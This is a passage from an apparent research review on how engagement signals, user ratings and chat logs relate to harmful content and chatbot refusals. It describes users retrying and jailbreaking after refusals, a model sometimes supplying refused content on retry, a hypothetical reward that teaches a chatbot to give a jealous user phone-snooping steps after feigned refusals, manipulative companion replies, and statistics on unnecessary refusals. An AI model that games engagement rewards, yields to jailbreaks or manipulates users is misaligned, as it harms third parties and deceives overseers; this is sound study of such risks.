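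Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, drew wide attention to the fact that Facebook's formula counted an angry reaction as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook gave the same weight to all five of its new reactions, including the heart. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the reasoning was that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response than a like did. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like, and that they didn't know this would spread those posts further.

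A 2019 proposal to lower the reactions' value failed at the last moment. Facebook later cut it to 1.5 likes and eventually set the angry face to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a second-hand summary. In the example, the insult's score would drop to 320 and then to 260, still higher than the recipe's if comments kept their weight. People at Facebook had to decide for themselves that anger was a poor reason to show someone a post, because they couldn't have learned that from the number of angry faces.

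### What users say they want

If engagement is a poor measure of what users want, a platform could ask them directly which posts they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far engagement differs from users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and answered questions about them.

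The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings ordinarily vary). They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Overall, users wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06, but they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

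Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's tweets, about twenty per person, by what that person had asked to see. The ten top-rated tweets were less angry and less hostile than the ones Twitter had picked. But hostility fell almost entirely because people saw fewer tweets attacking their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

This result matters more for refusal than the headline numbers. People rated hostile tweets lower when the hostility was aimed at them but largely tolerated it when it was aimed at others, even though the ratings recorded their considered opinions rather than their clicks. The pool had only twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. Still, the finding gives little reason to hope that more reflective ratings from the same users would protect third parties.

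Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied which kinds of engagement lead the algorithm to promote values that conflict with users' own. They asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. They compared rankings of these values using a correlation from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Users' values matched those in posts from accounts they followed fairly well (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly negatively correlated with their own (−0.15).

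Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies showed almost no match among Republicans (0.06) and a slight mismatch among Democrats (−0.07), presumably because people reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This weighting could plausibly explain why the algorithm's choices opposed Republicans' values, but the explanation is untested. The engagement data came from only 149 people, and in a replication the algorithm's choices matched Republicans' values very slightly.

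If the same holds for chatbots, a deliberate thumbs up would be a better guide to what users value than whether they sent another message. But it wouldn't help teach a chatbot to refuse a user who values getting into a partner's phone.

### Overriding engagement

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that in 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The company trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world", and demoted those posts. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable material in the feed than the first attempt but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said that the company never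 changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

This is probably the best example of users teaching a platform to withhold something. It worked because Facebook asked people to judge strangers' posts by their effect on the world. The number of visits, which is more similar to a chatbot's engagement score, conflicted with those judgements, and managers had to choose between the two. Even the survey question may partly reflect outside standards. Former employees cited by Cunningham and colleagues say Facebook chose the wording because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

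Outside researchers can now rerank feeds without a platform's help, using browser extensions that reorder posts as they load. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment on X. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those expressing at least four. For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down one group's feeds, reducing the group's exposure to them by 91%.

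These users came to feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and reported less anger while scrolling. The 2024 manuscript reports no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But all the differences were in the direction of less engagement, and the experiment was too small and short to rule out a modest loss.

A larger experiment found clearer effects on use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, following 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking raised compassionate or well-reasoned posts and lowered insults and moral outrage, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the five rankings slightly reduced hostility between parties, by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on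 Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford quotes Stray as saying the team doesn't know why the platforms differ.

The gain on X suggests that a platform can sometimes remove hostile material without losing engagement, perhaps because its existing formula wasn't very good at holding people's attention. But users of the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly because of the added news and a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that demoted toxic posts was one of the two that clearly reduced hostility, but it had no significant effect on reported experiences. So neither time spent nor satisfaction reliably measured the social benefit.

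All of these experiments used either a classifier or an outside rating of news sources to select which posts to move. They measured engagement only afterwards, to see whether moving the posts had reduced it.

### When less engagement pays off later

The evidence so far comes mostly from tests that lasted days or months. The strongest argument for optimising engagement is that platforms should measure it for longer, since people may tire of material they can't resist today. Cunningham and colleagues collect three results that support this argument, and Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes another, from an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications.

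| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from one group's ranking | After 1 month, more activity (about 0.4% more posts seen) | After 2 years, less activity |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After 3 weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time above the comparison group's |
| YouTube ranked by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
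| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Less use | After 1 year, more use |

In each case, the worse product had better early results. Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so a company relying on an ordinary test would have picked the wrong version. The Facebook ranking result is the most relevant here because it concerns a set of quality measures that the company had built up over years. Removing them looked like a small gain after a month but became a loss within two years.

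Meta (2022) describes how Instagram switched from choosing notifications by how likely a user was to tap them to estimating how much extra activity each would cause. Someone who opens the app every morning will tap a notification but would have opened it anyway. With this method, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

Long-run retention helped these companies test ideas for reducing harm, but the ideas came from engineers. In every row of the table, engineers had already decided what to demote or stop sending, and retention data later showed that they had been right. Using retention to find the right ranking weights is much harder than using it to test a change already chosen. Cunningham and colleagues explain that companies would need many large, long experiments to cover even a small part of the possible combinations of weights, and that ordinary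 usage data mix up the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

The type of content matters too. The quality scores that made the biggest difference at Facebook dealt with clickbait and pages full of ads. These annoy the people who click on them, so it makes sense that those people eventually click less. None of the four results involves a user who enjoyed something that harmed someone else.

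Surveys about single posts offer a quicker signal than retention. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But such predictions are crude. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys in ranking, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as "far from pervasive". Several platforms said that at least one of their surveys predicted retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys improves retention.

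### Reports, and people who abuse them

Users can also report a post, hide it or block its author to tell a platform that something is wrong, without waiting for a survey. These signals are rare but informative. At Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook trained a model to predict who would hide a post and added its predictions to the ranking, the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, and people rated posts as more worth their time.

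That is an exception to the general pattern, since the model learned from users' reactions and the feed showed less harmful material. But those reactions were very different from clicks and likes, because the only purpose of pressing the X in the corner of a post is to object to it.

Users also know things that raters don't. Meta regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced problems such as bullying in the past week. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such surveys can pick up harassment that classifiers miss, since a message that looks harmless to a stranger may be threatening when it comes from a particular person. The target of abuse on a social network is often a user, and so can report it.

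People also report posts merely because they disagree with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported tweets and accounts to help themselves or a cause. Organised groups, known as brigades, file complaints together to suppress an opponent's posts. A platform that automatically demoted the most-reported posts would let these groups control the feed.

Platforms have therefore limited how much reports can do. Some cap the influence of any one kind of complaint, and some have explored trust scores for users, which help decide whether a complaint should demote a post at once or send it to a human reviewer. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its trained reviewers should check against the rules first. Facebook also found it useful to look for negative reactions from many different kinds of people, which a single brigade would find harder to fake.

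Facebook designed a "hate bait" detector to demote posts that provoke a flood of hateful comments. Roose and colleagues report that the company applied it to groups but not to pages. Two people with knowledge of the decision said the policy team had feared it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, disputed this and said that bad actors could have hurt a page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments. Whatever the motive, the weakness he described was real. If a platform treats hostile comments as evidence against a post, anyone can leave such comments to get the post demoted.

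### From feeds to chatbots

User reports lose most of their value when applied to chatbots, because a chatbot writes what its user asked for, while a feed shows posts by other people that the viewer may find upsetting or threatening. Someone who receives a threat on Instagram has a reason to report it. A user who asks a chatbot for a threat and gets a good one has no such reason, and the person it is meant for can't report it through the chatbot. Reports could still catch harmful output that the user didn't request.

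The closest match on social media to a harmful chatbot request is material that people go looking for. Milli and colleagues cite research which found that YouTube viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than the algorithm's recommendations. A company that wants to keep such videos away from willing viewers can't expect those viewers' ratings to help much.

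Platforms can also check whether people with different interests agree about a post, since thousands of them can see it. Facebook's researchers found in 2020 that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments popular with one side. Chatbots mostly lack this check, because an answer in a private chat usually has one reader, and the people who send a given harmful request are likely to want the same thing.

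The small effect of demoting posts on engagement may not carry over to chatbot refusals either. When a platform demotes a post, another takes its place, and users can easily miss the change. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience at all. A chatbot's refusal replaces the whole answer, and the user knows what is missing. The reranking experiments therefore probably understate how much refusals would lower a chatbot's ratings. Partial compliance might be more like demoting a post, if the user doesn't notice that details are missing.

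The lesson about short tests should carry over best, since chatbot companies also use brief A/B tests to choose between versions. But a longer test will help only where the chatbot's mistake eventually hurts the user. A jealous man who gets a chatbot's help breaking into his partner's phone has what he wanted, so he has less reason to leave than a reader tricked by clickbait. Longer tests are more likely to catch over-refusal, because a person who can't get help with a frozen program is directly affected and may stop using the chatbot over several months.

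## Experiments and votes on how people judge refusals

Researchers have counted votes on real prompts and run experiments to see whether people rate refusals above answers. People rated answers higher in every study, even when the request was for something illegal. Yet large majorities tell pollsters that chatbots shouldn't help with drugs, weapons or self-harm.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or call it a tie. They are therefore judging answers to their own requests, as chatbot users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. In a test, the classifier was right 88% of the time. PaschAvoids confusion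 by separating ethical refusals, which are based on harm, the law or decency, from technical refusals, which are based on the model's own limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. He calls it a disclaimer when a response voices an ethical concern but still answers.

| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
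| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals beat ordinary answers only 4% of the time, and technical refusals, in which the chatbot says it is unable to help, did so 13% of the time. Answers with an ethical disclaimer won 27% of the time, so voters minded a warning far less than a refusal. They also seem to dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones, although the two kinds came in response to different prompts.

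Most of the ethical refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects text about violence, crime and similar subjects, flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to them. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The 8% figure therefore mainly measures how people react to unnecessary refusals.

Refusals did somewhat better on flagged prompts, winning 11% and losing 43%, compared with 7% and 55% on other prompts. Apart from a small group of hate-speech prompts, they did best on requests about illicit activity. Across 443 illicit prompts, they won 15% of contests, lost 34% and tied 51%. Excluding ties, they won 31%, well short of the 50% needed for ratings to favour refusing. Even 31% is probably too high, since some of the wins may have come against another refusal.

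Pasch concludes that people accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly harmful. That may be true, but the result could also arise because the other model is more likely to refuse plainly illegal requests too, which turns losses into ties even if nobody approves of the refusal. The breakdown by prompt type doesn't account for whether the other model refused. It also gives identical results for violent and sexual prompts, and again for the two illicit categories, so it may contain a copying error.

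Among ethical refusals, responses one standard deviation longer than average won about 9 percentage points more often, a large difference given an average win rate of 8%. Repeating more of the user's subject added 1.6 points. Longer refusals may do better because they include an explanation or an alternative, but Pasch measured only their length and similarity to the prompt.

Arena voters aren't typical users, and some presumably visit to see what a model will refuse. They also see the other model's answer, which may make a refusal look worse than it would in an ordinary chat. All the models predate 2025, and newer ones may refuse more tactfully. Still, the votes matter commercially. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model how people choose between chatbots and found that strict refusal policies at companies with proprietary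 models let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts.

### An experiment with assigned motives

Arena votes don't show why anyone sent a prompt. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned motives by giving 480 Americans neutral questions, each with a short story about why the participant was asking. One question was how to recover deleted messages from a phone. In the harmless version, the participant was helping a relative who had accidentally deleted family photos and messages. In the malicious version, the participant wanted to expose private conversations from someone else's phone.

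GPT-4o wrote five responses to every question in advance: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that offered related help, partial compliance, and a full answer. Each participant rated eight responses, four for each kind of motive, which gave 3,840 ratings. One group got full answers when their motive was harmless and some form of refusal (including partial compliance) when it was malicious. The other group got the reverse.

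On a scale from 1 to 7, full answers averaged 5.52 for satisfaction. A flat refusal lowered this by 3.45 points, an explained refusal by 2.68 and a refusal with an alternative by 2.74. Partial compliance lowered it by only 1.41, less than half the damage of a flat refusal. The published regression results also allow a breakdown by motive:

| Response | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive |
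|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Zheng and colleagues report that people with a malicious motive resented correct refusals more than people with a harmless motive resented mistaken ones. The averages in the table show the opposite. The researchers relied on the coefficients for combining a refusal with a malicious motive, which are negative. But their regression also includes a penalty of 0.80 points for responses that didn't suit the motive, which applies to refusals of harmless requests but not of malicious ones. Motive and response together determine whether the response suits the motive, so the coefficients overlap completely and can't be interpreted separately. Adding them all up for each combination gives the averages in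 the table, where people with a malicious motive were less unhappy with a flat refusal than people with a harmless motive (2.4 against 1.7), and less frustrated by it.

Even so, people with a malicious motive put the full answer 3 points above the flat refusal, so their ratings would still favour answering.

The ratings in the malicious column can serve as a training reward if they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The full answer then scores 0.49 higher than a flat refusal and 0.21 higher than partial compliance. Suppose a chatbot initially withholds the details 99% of the time and is trained on this reward, with the penalty for drifting from the starting model set at β = 0.1. After training, it would withhold them about 42% of the time if it used flat refusals, and about 92% of the time if it used partial compliance. Partial compliance could therefore make safety training much easier to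 preserve, even though users would still rate the full answer higher.

It is doubtful how far this would carry over to dangerous requests. The 20 questions included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the researchers screened every response for harmful content, so a participant playing a fraudster who got a full answer received only ordinary public information. A general reply to such a question also leaves out little that anyone would miss, but someone who wants to get into a partner's phone needs the specific steps and would probably be much less happy with general remarks.

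The partly compliant responses were also deliberately vague and did not mention leaving anything out. Zheng and colleagues call the effect an "illusion of compliance". Participants rated these responses 1.34 points less compliant than full answers, compared with 4.18 points less for flat refusals. A chatbot that said what it was withholding, as in OpenAI's safe completions, might get lower ratings.

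The researchers also could not check whether people stayed in role. Participants assigned a malicious motive rated full answers about 5.8 out of 7 for ethical appropriateness and flat refusals about 4.1, although the survey told them to take their motive into account. Perhaps they forgot the motive and judged the question by its harmless wording. Real wrongdoers would probably rate refusals even lower, because they have something to gain from the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about over-refusal than about refusing people who mean harm.

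### How AI judges rate the same refusals

Zheng and colleagues also had five public reward models and GPT-4o score the responses. The user's motive affected these scores much more than it affected the human participants' judgments. When the prompt included a harmless motive, most of the models scored full or partial compliance highest, but when the motive was malicious, they scored flat and explained refusals highest. The participants had put full compliance first in both cases. Of the ways of being refused, people liked partial compliance most, but the reward models often scored it lowest, which may be one reason why the nine chatbots in the study seldom used it.

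However, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first, regardless of motive, on a second set of 440 prompts that sound harmful but can be innocent in context. A developer who used either model would be training the chatbot to answer such prompts.

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) made a similar comparison by asking GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to vote on the same pairs of responses as human voters in the Arena contests. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, 27% with Llama, and 8% with human voters. Part of this difference arises because the AI judges declared fewer ties, so wins per loss is a fairer comparison.

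| Wins per loss | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The AI judges agreed fairly closely with people about ordinary answers and technical refusals, but they favoured ethical refusals much more than people did. Pasch calls this tendency "moderation bias" and suggests that the judges' own safety training taught them to treat such refusals as good behaviour.

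This fits the idea that refusals are rated higher when the judge isn't the person who wanted the answer. It doesn't show that the AI judges were right. Most of the refused prompts weren't flagged as harmful, so the AI judges probably gave some of their extra approval to refusals that helped nobody. Pasch takes no position on how often chatbots should refuse.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A chatbot may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Unlike a safety refusal, which protects someone from harm, this protects the user from false information. If users welcomed any refusals, they would plausibly welcome this kind.

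In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 599 Americans judge AI refusals. Each participant saw responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and some were hallucinations (plausible but false answers). Depending on the participant's group, zero, two or four of the 18 were refusals.

On average, participants were happiest with correct answers, less happy with hallucinations, and least happy with refusals. They preferred hallucinations to refusals even though they rated the hallucinations 0.82 points less accurate than the correct answers on a five-point scale.

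Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. In the groups that saw two refusals, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. In the groups that saw four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. Safety refusals may not benefit in the same way, because explaining one often means telling users that they asked for something wrong. Explanations also improved ratings in the experiment with assigned motives, but that chatbot refused mild questions.

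Refusals had no clear effect on how people rated the system as a whole for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Training a chatbot on ratings of the whole product might therefore push it less towards answering everything than training it on ratings of each response. But ratings of the whole product wouldn't teach it to refuse, because systems that refused didn't score any higher. People also didn't consider the other answers from those systems more accurate. Participants had little reason to mind going without an answer, because the session lasted only about 17 minutes and they hadn't chosen the questions.

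### What people say chatbots should refuse

People sound much stricter when they haven't just been refused something. In each of two polls, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked more than 1,000 American adults what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do.

| Use of AI | Should not be allowed, January | Should not be allowed, April |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or giving instructions for self-harm | 88% | 86% |
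| Instructions for making illegal drugs | 87% | 86% |
| Hate speech against protected groups | 84% | 85% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 81% | 76% |
| Identifying private individuals in images without their consent | 78% | 77% |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 54% | 54% |

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, commissioned surveys in 33 countries, which also suggest that people are cautious about AI-generated content. According to an article by Angele Latham, no country showed wide support for letting AI generate sensitive content such as deepfakes of politicians or material offensive to minorities. Most Americans would let a person insult the national flag, but far fewer would let AI generate such insults.

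More than 80% of Americans would forbid instructions for making drugs, while refusals won only 31% of the decided Arena votes on illicit requests. These figures come from different people, and the few who ask a chatbot for a drug recipe may come largely from the 4% or 5% who think it should be allowed. The requests also differ, since pollsters ask about clear cases and chatbots get many ambiguous ones. Someone might also support a rule in general but resent it when it blocks their own request.

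It is hard to tell how much each of these contributes, because none of the studies compared a person's general opinion of refusals with the same person's rating of a refusal on a seriously harmful request. Zheng and colleagues came closest by asking participants afterwards which kinds of request chatbots should refuse. But the survey asked about broad categories, such as requests for private information like someone's address, while the answers participants had rated were to mild questions about family history and classic jokes.

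If general opinion is so much stricter, developers could learn more about refusal by asking people what a chatbot should do than by recording how they react to its answers. Facebook got useful judgements in a similar way when it asked whether posts were "bad for the world". But such answers aren't an engagement-derived signal, and following them directly would cause problems. In YouGov's April poll, 54% said AI tools shouldn't provide even general medical information, but 30% had already used AI to get health advice. A chatbot that followed the majority would refuse to give any of those people health advice.

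## What chat logs show about users after a refusal

After a refusal, users are usually less likely to send another message, and most who do are still trying to get what they asked for. This evidence comes from logs of real conversations, mostly from two public collections, so it reflects what people did rather than contest votes or survey answers. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a research site where people tried out different models in 2023. WildChat comes from a free chatbot, running on OpenAI's models, whose users agreed to share their chats.

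### The same prompt, refused and answered

A company could measure the effect of refusals with an A/B test, but it would have to answer harmful requests on purpose. Kireyev instead compared conversations in which a model happened to refuse a prompt with others in which it answered a nearly identical one. The people who sent these prompts should be similar on average, so the refusal probably caused any difference in what they did next.

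Kireyev started with 354,127 English conversations involving 15 models and had a language model label each first response as a refusal or not. Kireyev then measured whether the user sent another message, even an empty one. The analysis included only conversations whose opening prompt scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which uses a scale from 0 to 1.

One such prompt, for a series based on the film *Encanto*, asked for an episode in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and wrote the episode once.

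Few prompts recur so exactly, so the main method also compares prompts that are merely similar. It turns each prompt's content into a list of 1,024 numbers, adds the moderation score, and uses them to predict how likely the chatbot was to refuse and how likely the user was to write again after an answer. In one of the *Encanto* refusals, the predicted chance of another message after an answer was 29%. The user left, which counts as a shortfall of 29 percentage points. The method averages these differences over all refused conversations. It then corrects the average for the errors that the same predictions make on similar conversations in which the chatbot did answer. The result estimates

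E[Y(refused) − Y(answered) | refused]

where Y is 1 if the user writes again and 0 if not. In words, it is the effect of refusal on the people the chatbot actually refused.

### How many users leave

Kireyev had enough data for 13 precise estimates, covering 11 of the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each have two estimates, one from ordinary WildChat traffic and one from a sample containing only prompts above the moderation cut-off. Seven of the 13 estimates showed a statistically significant loss, from 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and the other six could be due to chance. The expected shares in the table follow from figures in Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors.

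| Model | Log | Expected to write again if answered | Change after a refusal, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | 34% | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | 28% | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 30% | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | 31% | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
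| GPT-4o | WildChat, ordinary | 18% | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 30% | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 10% | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 15% | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 11% | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, ordinary | 3% | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | under 2% | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
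| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | 8% | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | 25% | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the seven significant cases, refusal reduced the number of users who wrote again by between a quarter and a half. Kireyev notes that GPT-4o lost more users in ordinary traffic than among risky prompts, so the effect depends on who is using the model. Part of the difference arises because fewer users with risky prompts would have continued even without a refusal. Of the users who would otherwise have continued, GPT-4o lost 42% in ordinary traffic and 29% among risky prompts.

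The six null results don't show that users of those models were indifferent to refusals. Fewer than 2% of GPT-4.1-mini's users would have written again after an answer, so a refusal could hardly lower the figure. Some of those users may have been programs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that large numbers of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation, caused huge spikes in WildChat's later traffic. In GPT-4o-mini's ordinary traffic, very few users continued either, and a second classifier disagreed with 82% of the refusal labels. For GPT-4o-mini's risky prompts, the interval is wide enough to include a loss of 11 points.

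The comparison would fail if users who were refused differed from the others in some way that their prompts didn't reveal. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. Matching only closely similar prompts typically changed the estimates by about one point. When the second classifier relabelled every response, the three GPT-4 models in the risky sample still lost 6.8 to 13.8 points, but Vicuna-13b's loss was no longer significant and the untuned Llama-13b had a small but significant loss. The GPT-4 results are therefore fairly secure, while the smaller estimates depend on what counts as a refusal.

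The study measures only whether a user sends one more message in the same conversation. Someone who gives up on a refused request may still come back the next day, so we can't infer how refusals affect retention. Kireyev also warns that people who use research sites tend to be enthusiasts and testers, and that the numbers may not apply to consumer products.

The results are even harder to apply to seriously harmful requests. The moderation cut-off was low enough to include harmless prompts, such as the *Encanto* prompt and a multiple-choice question about a facial nerve, so the estimates combine justified refusals with mistaken ones. The method also needs a model that sometimes answers. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, often so predictably that Kireyev couldn't estimate the effect precisely. The same problem would arise with the worst requests if models always refuse them.

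### When refusals drew more messages

The estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo goes in the opposite direction. About 33% of its users wrote again after a refusal, while about 25% would have done so after an answer. This increase could easily be due to chance once Kireyev allows for the fact that 76% of the conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. It would be statistically significant if every conversation had come from a different person.

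The count was high because 41% of the messages users sent after GPT-3.5-turbo refused were empty. An empty message makes the chatbot respond again, and in a spot check it often produced the content it had just refused. In the other 12 cases, at most 5.5% of the messages after refusals were empty.

Of the messages that contained text, 61% repeated or rephrased the request and 17% escalated to jailbreak-style pressure. Another 11% complained, and 2% were thanks, goodbyes or small talk. If the empty messages count as retries, about 87% of all messages after a refusal were attempts to get past it.

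Across all 13 cases, 83% of messages after an ordinary answer also repeated or refined the earlier request, as when someone asks for a change to a story, so repeating a request isn't always a sign of conflict. Jailbreak attempts and complaints better distinguish refusals from ordinary answers. Among messages with text, jailbreak attempts made up 20% after a refusal and 7% after an answer, while complaints made up 8% after a refusal and 1% after an answer.

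Kireyev also traced the increase to particular users and particular refusals. Many of the original comparisons were between two attempts by the same person. When Kireyev compared refused users only with other people who had sent similar prompts, the increase under this way of matching shrank from 7.0 points to 1.9.

The increase also came entirely from short refusals. Half of GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals were about 62 characters or shorter, roughly the length of a stock apology. These raised the chance of another message by an estimated 14.3 percentage points, while longer refusals barely changed it. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the pattern fits the empty messages, since a user who gets a one-line apology loses little by trying again.

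### What a reward for more messages would teach

Suppose a developer scores a response 1 if the user writes again and 0 if not. We can put Kireyev's averages into the formula for reward training, with β = 0.1, assuming they apply equally to every prompt. Training would then lower the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate on risky prompts from 16% to about 5% and raise GPT-3.5-turbo's from 9% to about 18%.

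The second result could look like a safety improvement on a chart of refusal rates, but training would favour the refusals that users resist most and give no reward for refusals that make users drop the request. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the most resisted refusals were short stock replies, and the model sometimes complied on the next attempt.

If the reward counts every message in a conversation, the chatbot can get an even higher reward by giving in late. Suppose a jealous user asks how to read a partner's texts. A chatbot that firmly declines and offers help with a difficult conversation may get one more message or none. If it gives the steps at once, it may get a thank-you. If it refuses three times, a little less firmly each time, and then gives the steps, it gets at least three more messages. The last conversation has the most engagement, but the partner is no safer than if the chatbot had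 answered immediately.

Chatbots can also prolong conversations that users are trying to end. Kireyev cites experiments on companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, in which emotionally manipulative replies to a goodbye made people engage more afterwards.

The developer could try to fix the reward by ignoring retries, jailbreak attempts and empty messages. On Kireyev's figures for GPT-3.5-turbo, only about 4% of refused users would then count as having continued, because almost all the others who continued were trying to get past the refusal. After an answer, about 23% would still count if the developer removed empty messages and jailbreak attempts but kept ordinary requests for changes. The corrected signal would measure satisfaction better, but it would heavily penalise refusals, which the raw count rewarded.

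### Praise and thumbs up for risky answers

A developer might instead look for signs of approval in what users write. But Liu and colleagues found that in both logs, the prompts that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than other prompts.

Praise also seemed to mean different things in LMSYS and WildChat. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praised answers were of the lowest quality, and many were jailbreak attempts. In WildChat, they were of the highest quality, perhaps because users were thanking the chatbot for good answers to difficult requests. Training a chatbot on praise from both sites would therefore reward compliance with jailbreaks in LMSYS as well as helpfulness in WildChat.

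Liu and colleagues found that refusals were about equally rare whatever the feedback, and concluded that people mostly complain about poor answers, not refusals. But refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, so each sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 25 refusals for LMSYS and fewer than 10 for WildChat. With so few refusals, the comparison could have missed a substantial difference. It also relied on the user's next message. Kireyev's results suggest that many people leave after a refusal, and software that looks for complaints in the next message would record no feedback from them.

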